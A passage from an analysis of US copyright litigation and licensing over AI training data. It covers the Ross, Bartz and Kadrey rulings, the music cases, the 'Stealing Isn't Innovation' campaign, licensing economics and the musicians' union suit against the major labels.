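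There are good reasons not to apply the ruling much more widely. Before the appeal hearing, Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, noted that Ross competed more directly with the owner of the works than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI do. That direct competition makes the case useful against a music generator but a poor guide to a general assistant. The decision also binds only federal courts in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, while most of the large AI cases are in California and New York.

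Commentators disagree about the ruling's merits and reach. Authors Alliance argued in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the judges misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection to words when there are very few ways to express an idea. A headnote that closely tracks a judge's statement of the law is an obvious candidate for merger. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, read the court as ruling out fair use wherever a market for training licences exists or is emerging. If other courts adopted that rule, the campaign would have most of what it wants. But in its opening summary, the court relied on direct competition and similar purpose and did not mention a licensing market.

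In a supporting brief in the Ross case, the AI Coalition for Data Integrity and its co-signatories, including the Writers Guild of America West, argued that dilution is a recognised harm in AI training cases. The case did little to test that argument, because Ross was a straightforward substitute for Westlaw and the court could find harm without it.

### Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on generative AI within days of each other in June 2025. Both found that training a language model on books was highly transformative and ruled for the developer on training, but they disagreed on nearly every other issue that matters to the campaign.

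In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had collected. The company downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, and later bought print books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It kept the files in a central library and trained Claude on selections from it. The authors did not allege that Claude gave users copies of their books. Judge William Alsup held that the training and the scanning of purchased books were fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not. Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) called this "a somewhat nuanced path" through the dispute.

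The ruling weakens the members' second and third premises. Alsup dismissed the concern that training would lead to competing books, comparing it to a complaint that teaching children to write well produces more writers. He also held that authors have no right to a market in licences for this kind of training. Under the ruling, a developer can buy a copy, scan it and train on it without asking anyone. The author gets only her share of one sale, whereas the campaign wants developers to negotiate permission with her.

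The members were right, however, that a developer can be separately liable for where it gets its copies. Alsup let the claim over the pirated library go forward as a class action. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work wilfully infringed, so a class covering some 500,000 books exposed Anthropic, in theory, to $75 billion in damages. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. The court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills.

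Anthropic paid $3,000 a book to settle piracy claims after Alsup had ruled in its favour on training, so the figure is not a price for training on a book. Under his ruling, a developer that had bought every book would not have faced the piracy claims. The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review his ruling on training, so it sets no precedent for either side.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for downloading their books from pirate sites and training its Llama models on them. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta, but wrote that such training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. He found that Llama could not reproduce more than about 50 words from any of the books, so it did not replace them, and he rejected the argument about lost licence fees as circular. He accepted market dilution, in which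 AI-generated works compete with the originals, as a kind of harm and expected it to win many cases for authors, but these authors had barely argued it and had offered no meaningful evidence.

Chhabria criticised Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren, because no child taught to write can produce countless competing books with almost no effort. He thought dilution would do little harm to famous authors, whose readers want their books in particular, but much more to unknown writers. His reasoning is the best judicial support so far for the members' third premise, although the authors lost the case. Later plaintiffs will find dilution hard to prove, because they need sales figures or a convincing economic model that separates the effect of AI-generated books from everything else that affects the book market.

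The two judges also treated piracy differently. Alsup analysed Anthropic's pirated library as a separate use, whereas Chhabria judged Meta's downloads by their purpose, which was training, and found both the downloads and the training fair. The Office takes a position between the two, that piracy counts against a developer but isn't decisive. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stressed that both decisions depended on the evidence before each judge. Better evidence might have reversed the result, especially in *Kadrey*.

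### The music cases and the next rulings

The campaign's members should have their best chance of winning on purpose and market harm in cases against music generators. The three major record groups sued two of them, Suno and Udio, in June 2024. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies the following month. Each settlement came with a licensing deal and left the fair-use question undecided between the parties.

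The music case closest to a fair-use ruling concerns a general-purpose assistant, Anthropic's Claude. The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic over song lyrics in 2023. In March 2026 they asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule without a trial that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics to 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's output, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic asked for the opposite ruling in April. It argued that the training was fair use and that users, not the company, cause any lyrics to appear, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

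Lee heard the motions on 21 October but issued no ruling that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). She seemed open to the defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use, Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported. Nine days later she sounded less patient. According to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue. The categories matter because the publishers can argue lost sales, the oldest kind of harm, if Claude prints a song's actual words, but need to argue dilution if it writes new lyrics in a familiar style. Lee would then have to choose between Alsup's view of dilution and Chhabria's.

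In a separate suit, the publishers accuse Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, of copying lyrics from more than 20,000 songs. A judge dismissed those claims on 4 November but allowed the publishers to amend and refile them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is hearing the consolidated copyright cases against OpenAI, in which the defendants have also asked for judgment without a trial. The Copyright Alliance (2026) filed a brief against them in October, arguing that they rely too heavily on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, that *Warhol* has weakened the older fair-use rulings, and that a robust market for training licences already exists. Stein must follow the federal appeals court in New York, but not the California decisions in *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The appeals court decided both *Google Books*, the developers'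 favourite precedent, and *Texaco*, the owners' best authority for counting lost licence fees.

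## What licensing the campaign wants and whether it can work

Wherever courts reject the fair-use defence, developers will need licences. The campaign wants these to be free-market licences, which copyright owners grant voluntarily at a negotiated price. An owner can negotiate directly, as a big record label would, or join a collective licensing body, which negotiates for many owners and shares out the money. The U.S. Copyright Office counts both as voluntary licensing. The member list on the campaign's *Core Principles for Artificial Intelligence Applications* page includes several collective bodies, among them ASCAP and BMI, which license public performances of songs, and the Copyright Clearance Center, which licenses text.

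| Arrangement | Must each owner agree first? | Who sets the price? | Does the third principle allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct licence | Yes | Owner and developer | Yes |
| Voluntary collective licence | Yes, by joining the body | Collective body and developer | Yes |
| Extended collective licence | No, but owners can withdraw | Collective body and developer | Not as written |
| Compulsory licence | No | The law, or officials acting under it | No |
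| Opt-out | No, but owners can object | Nobody, since use is normally free | No |

Extended collective licensing, which some European countries use for other purposes, is the hardest option to judge against the campaign's principles. A government might authorise a body that already represents many illustrators to license every illustration, including those by people who never joined. Anyone who objects can withdraw and negotiate alone. Bargaining still sets the price, so the scheme is closer to a free market than a compulsory licence is. But the third principle requires authorisation from "all rightsholders", and the scheme could cover illustrators who have never heard of it and so haven't authorised the use of their work.

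Some of the campaign's members are less strict than its principle. The Authors Guild proposed an extended licence to the U.S. Copyright Office, partly to pay authors for books that developers had already trained on. It reasoned that nobody can yet remove whole works from a trained model at scale, so it is too late to ask permission for those books. The Graphic Artists Guild thought such a scheme might suit visual artists. The Recording Academy opposed it and wanted direct licensing by default, with voluntary collective licences for independent musicians who lack the leverage to get a deal. This division roughly follows what each group's members own, since a label can license a million recordings in one negotiation, while a freelance illustrator may struggle to get a developer to negotiate at all.

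### The declaration of January 2026

On 22 January 2026 the campaign launched "Stealing Isn't Innovation", a declaration promoted through full-page newspaper advertisements and social media. According to PetaPixel's *Hollywood Stars and Visual Artists Kickstart Anti-AI Campaign* (2026), it had more than 700 initial signatories, including Scarlett Johansson, Cate Blanchett, Questlove and R.E.M. The Authors Guild listed George Saunders, Jonathan Franzen and Jodi Picoult among the members who signed.

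The declaration quoted in Complete Music Update's *Hundreds of US creators tell big tech* (2026) accuses some of the biggest technology companies of building AI platforms on creators' work without authorisation, which it calls "theft, plain and simple". It praises the AI companies that have obtained material through "licensing deals and partnerships" and argues that with such deals "it is possible to have it all", meaning fast-developing AI and respect for creators' rights. It doesn't propose a price or a particular bill.

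The campaign's launch announcement also demanded that creators "retain the right to opt out of GenAI training altogether". This demand does not appear in the passages of the declaration that Complete Music Update quoted. The full text is in Allegro's *“Stealing Isn’t Innovation” campaign launches* (2026).

Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with a rule of prior permission, because an owner who does nothing has already refused and has nothing to opt out of. The sentence makes more sense as a right to turn down every offer, which would just rule out compulsory licences again. It follows a description of licensing in which any use the licence doesn't cover remains forbidden, and the same announcement calls for "free market licensing".

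Because the sentence refers to "creators" and not to copyright owners, it could also mean that a singer may withdraw her recordings from a training licence her label has signed. That would be a substantial new right, since copyright gives her no such veto once she has assigned the recordings. Labels that want to license whole catalogues might well resist it. The announcement doesn't make clear which meaning the campaign intended.

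The phrase was a poor choice in any case, because "opt-out" usually means a rule that the campaign's members oppose. A2IM and RIAA told the U.S. Copyright Office that there was "no basis in law or policy" for imposing one. Ed Newton-Rex, who has run opt-out schemes for AI companies and now certifies models trained without unlicensed work, said that even the best-run schemes "get missed by most people who have the chance to opt out" (The Art Newspaper, 2024). One technical way to opt out is robots.txt, a file that a website can post to tell automated programs what not to collect. But an artist can't post one on a site she doesn't control, and the Copyright Alliance complained that using one to block AI companies could also block search engines.

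The Office agreed that making owners opt out is inconsistent with the principle of consent. But it said that if Congress ever created an exception for AI training, a right to opt out would at least let owners block some unwanted uses or negotiate terms.

### The critics and the Copyright Alliance's reply

In February 2026 Luke Hogg of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, and Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge published a critical essay, *Copyright and AI Policy Needs Precision, Not Panic*. They argued that collecting data from websites, training on it and producing output that copies a work raise different legal questions, and that the word "theft" conflates them. They pointed to the *Bartz* ruling, in which the judge treated the training and the pirated library separately.

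Their second objection was that laws based on the campaign's view would favour the owners of large catalogues and the technology companies rich enough to negotiate with them, while small publishers, start-ups, researchers and working artists would lose out. They preferred to enforce copyright against infringing output and to pursue transparency and various forms of compensation without turning "the entire internet into a toll road". They spent much of the rest of the essay attacking the NO FAKES Act, which the campaign supports. The bill covers digital replicas of people's voices and faces.

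The Copyright Alliance, an ally of the campaign, replied in March in IPWatchdog's *A Response to Opposition of the ‘Stealing Isn’t Innovation’ Campaign*. It said the campaign supports licences between "willing buyers and sellers" and then had over 1,000 supporters. It argued that independent artists will be even worse off if training needs no licence, because they will have no control over their work and "nothing to offer in a negotiation". It added that licensing independent work on a large scale is an old problem with several practical solutions, which developers have prevented by insisting on free use.

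The Alliance is right about bargaining power, because a photographer can't charge for something that anyone may take without asking. But the right to refuse does little for a photographer whom no developer approaches. Evidence for the critics on this point comes from a member of the campaign, the Graphic Artists Guild. It told the U.S. Copyright Office that image-generator companies find it hard to license from individual artists because the companies need so many pictures. The Guild said this puts those artists at a disadvantage against stock agencies and publishers. The Alliance's article doesn't explain how its practical solutions would overcome this.

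The critics have the better argument about the word "theft". It fairly describes how some authors feel, but judges have found some training lawful, and the Alliance didn't really address the distinction between acquiring a book and training on it. The court rulings make it hard to accept the Alliance's description of the slogan as "simple and obvious, and difficult to contest".

### Whether developers could license enough

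Developers told the Office that they could not license the works they need. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated that paying each owner more than a negligible sum would cost AI developers "tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year". TechNet, a technology trade group, put the number of works needed to train an effective model at tens of billions, so a fee of $1 per work per year would reach the lower end of Andreessen Horowitz's range.

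Meta objected that its models learn from internet reviews and other casual writing, and that it would be impossible to locate every author, let alone negotiate with each one. Hugging Face was more worried about competition. It warned of a "worst of both worlds" outcome in which developers had to pay millions of dollars for large collections of works, so only the biggest companies could afford to train new models, while the original creators still received negligible amounts.

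The rights holders replied that licensing is, as the Copyright Alliance put it, "a normal cost of doing business". The Authors Guild asked why authors' work should be free when AI companies spend billions on computing power. Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, said that large collections for training were "already readily available". The Copyright Alliance and the News/Media Alliance, a campaign member, pointed out that tiny royalties add up over time, as they do in music streaming.

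A hypothetical pool shows how much depends on whom the developers have to pay. Suppose they pay in $1 billion a year and a collective body divides it equally, ignoring its own costs:

| Hypothetical pool | Number of owners | Payment to each owner per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 500,000 | $2,000 |
| $1 billion | 1 billion | $1 |

A scheme might cover half a million professional authors, musicians and photographers. The number of people who have ever posted a review or a holiday picture is closer to a billion. Developers would need $2 trillion a year to pay each of those people $2,000, and if the payment were only $1 each, the body might spend more than that on finding each person. So a16z's argument is strong against a duty to pay everyone whose words or pictures end up in a dataset, but much weaker against a duty to pay for commercially published songs or novels, whose owners are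 fewer and easier to find.

No real market would pay every owner the same. Developers want material that is clean, well organised or newly released, and may give it more weight in training. That favours professional work, but it also means a novelist with a small readership might get far less than the average.

Several companies already sell models that they describe as fully licensed, including image generators from Getty and Adobe. Another firm, 273 Ventures, assembled a legally cleared dataset of more than two trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a text model processes, and used it to build a language model for lawyers. Newton-Rex's organisation, Fairly Trained, has certified more music models than any other kind. Meta replied that there was "no evidence" that licensed and out-of-copyright data could produce a competitive state-of-the-art model, but it conceded that this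 would depend partly on what the model produces. The examples show that licensing can work for music, stock images and specialised text, but not that anyone could build a leading general assistant this way.

Revenue sharing would partly address Hugging Face's worry about small firms. The Copyright Clearance Center suggested that owners could accept a share of later revenue instead of an upfront fee, and the Office thought this might suit smaller developers. It would not help a company that gives its model away, because there would be no revenue to share. Meta said it could not afford fees based on what other people do with its freely released models, and could not keep track of those uses. The Office expected much of academic researchers' work to be fair use and need no licence.

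Collective licensing may also break competition law, because owners agree a price together. The Authors Guild wanted Congress to grant an exemption. The U.S. Copyright Office noted that courts have allowed collective licences where buyers can still deal directly with individual owners, and it encouraged the Justice Department to give guidance.

Overall, the Office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention. It rejected a compulsory licence because such licences take years to set up and can fix rates and practices that are then hard to undo. Almost nobody on either side had asked for one. The Office wrote that Congress should consider a targeted remedy, such as extended collective licensing, if the market fails for specific types of work.

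The campaign can be pleased with most of this, but the third principle, as written, doesn't permit the Office's fallback arrangement. Waiting also hurts owners, because developers keep training models in the meantime. And the Office acknowledged that uncertainty over fair use may distort the market it wants to observe, partly because some companies won't buy licences while they expect to win in court.

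### The market in 2026

The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) is a running list of agreements, including direct deals and collective licences. The Alliance updated it on 15 October 2026 and presents it as proof of "robust and expanding licensing markets". A long list is good evidence that willing buyers exist, but it can't show what share of training material they pay for.

Some of the clearest examples are in music, where deals ended several of the record companies' lawsuits in late 2025. Universal and Udio agreed in October to build a licensed platform. In November, Suno took over Songkick, Warner's concert-listings service, as part of an agreement between the two companies. Udio's forthcoming service will let fans make covers, remixes and new tracks based on opted-in artists and recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against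 Universal and Warner*. Sony, the third major label, had not settled with Udio or Suno by July 2026.

This market is still incomplete, as Suno's position shows. Suno has a licence from one major label, but in September 2026 the other two, Universal and Sony, sued it again, this time over its v6 models. They argued that Suno had found a roundabout way to train the models on unlicensed music (Campbell, 2026, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*). This is a normal result of free-market licensing, in which each owner may hold out for better terms or refuse altogether. It is manageable when three companies own much of the commercial catalogue, but a text developer would face the same problem with vastly more owners.

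Licensing prices are mostly secret. Created by Humans, a platform where authors can license books to AI developers, launched in January 2025. Its head, Trip Adler, said the opportunity could be "bigger than ebooks, bigger than audiobooks", but called the value of the data "the billion dollar question" and gave Publishers Weekly (2025) no figures. Without published prices, authors can hardly judge whether an offer is generous, and nobody outside the deals can tell whether a typical payment is closer to $2,000 or $1.

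### Who gets the money

The owner who signs a licence is often not the person who sang or played. According to Complete Music Update's *US musicians’ union sues Universal and Warner over AI deals* (2026), the major music companies plan to ask artists before letting users clone their voices, and to ask songwriters before allowing remixes. But they seemed likely to include their whole catalogues in the training of Udio's model without consulting either group. Session musicians, whom labels hire to play on other artists' recordings, would probably get nothing, according to the same article.

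The American Federation of Musicians (AFM), a union with 70,000 members that joined the campaign at its launch, sued Universal and Warner over this on 5 June 2026. Its amended complaint of 24 July names Universal Music Group and two Warner companies, Warner Records and Atlantic. All of the majors' US labels work with the RIAA, another founding member, so one member of the campaign is now suing companies that another represents.

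The dispute is about a contract, not fair use. The AFM interprets Article 21 of its agreement with the labels, a clause on "new uses", as requiring them to notify the union and pay the musicians when they license a recording for a purpose the agreement doesn't cover. The union argues that AI training is such a purpose. It also quotes the labels' 2024 lawsuits, in which they warned that AI music would "substantially dilute the royalty pools paid out to artists".

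In a letter quoted by Music Business Worldwide, Universal answered that the clause only carries over rates from other AFM agreements and is "not an open-ended royalty provision". On this reading, a label that licensed an old recording for a film would owe the musicians any rate that another AFM agreement set for film work. It would owe them nothing under the clause for AI training, because no AFM agreement sets a rate for that. The two sides were already bargaining over a new agreement, and Warner accused the union of trying to place "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales". In a public statement carried by PYMNTS, Universal said that its AI deals ensure that "artists and songwriters" are compensated, but did not mention session players.

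The labels asked the court to dismiss the case in August, and the union filed its opposition in September. Judge Edgardo Ramos was still considering the matter in mid-September, according to Houghton (2026), in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*. If he lets the case continue, the labels may have to disclose the terms of their AI deals and the recordings they licensed. Their argument about a missing rate would explain why they haven't paid, but it explains less clearly why they haven't told the union which recordings are involved.

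The deals that the AFM objects to appear to satisfy the third principle's rule on copyright, because the copyright owners consented and negotiated a price. The principle also protects performers' "voices and likenesses", but a session guitarist's part is not really either. Under the principle, "creators and copyright owners" must keep exclusive control, but it doesn't explain what should happen when the two disagree. The AFM's own campaign, *Human Made Human Paid*, goes further and demands consent, credit and compensation whenever developers use musicians' work, regardless of who owns it.

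The campaign rejects compulsory licensing for AI, but a compulsory licence can guarantee session players a share of the royalties. Internet radio stations in the United States can play recordings under one, and section 114(g) of the Copyright Act reserves 5% of the royalties for session musicians and backing singers and 45% for the featured artists. A free-market training licence has no such guarantee, so the musicians have to negotiate their share with the labels. The AFM's talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Hollywood Records were due to resume on 3 November 2026.
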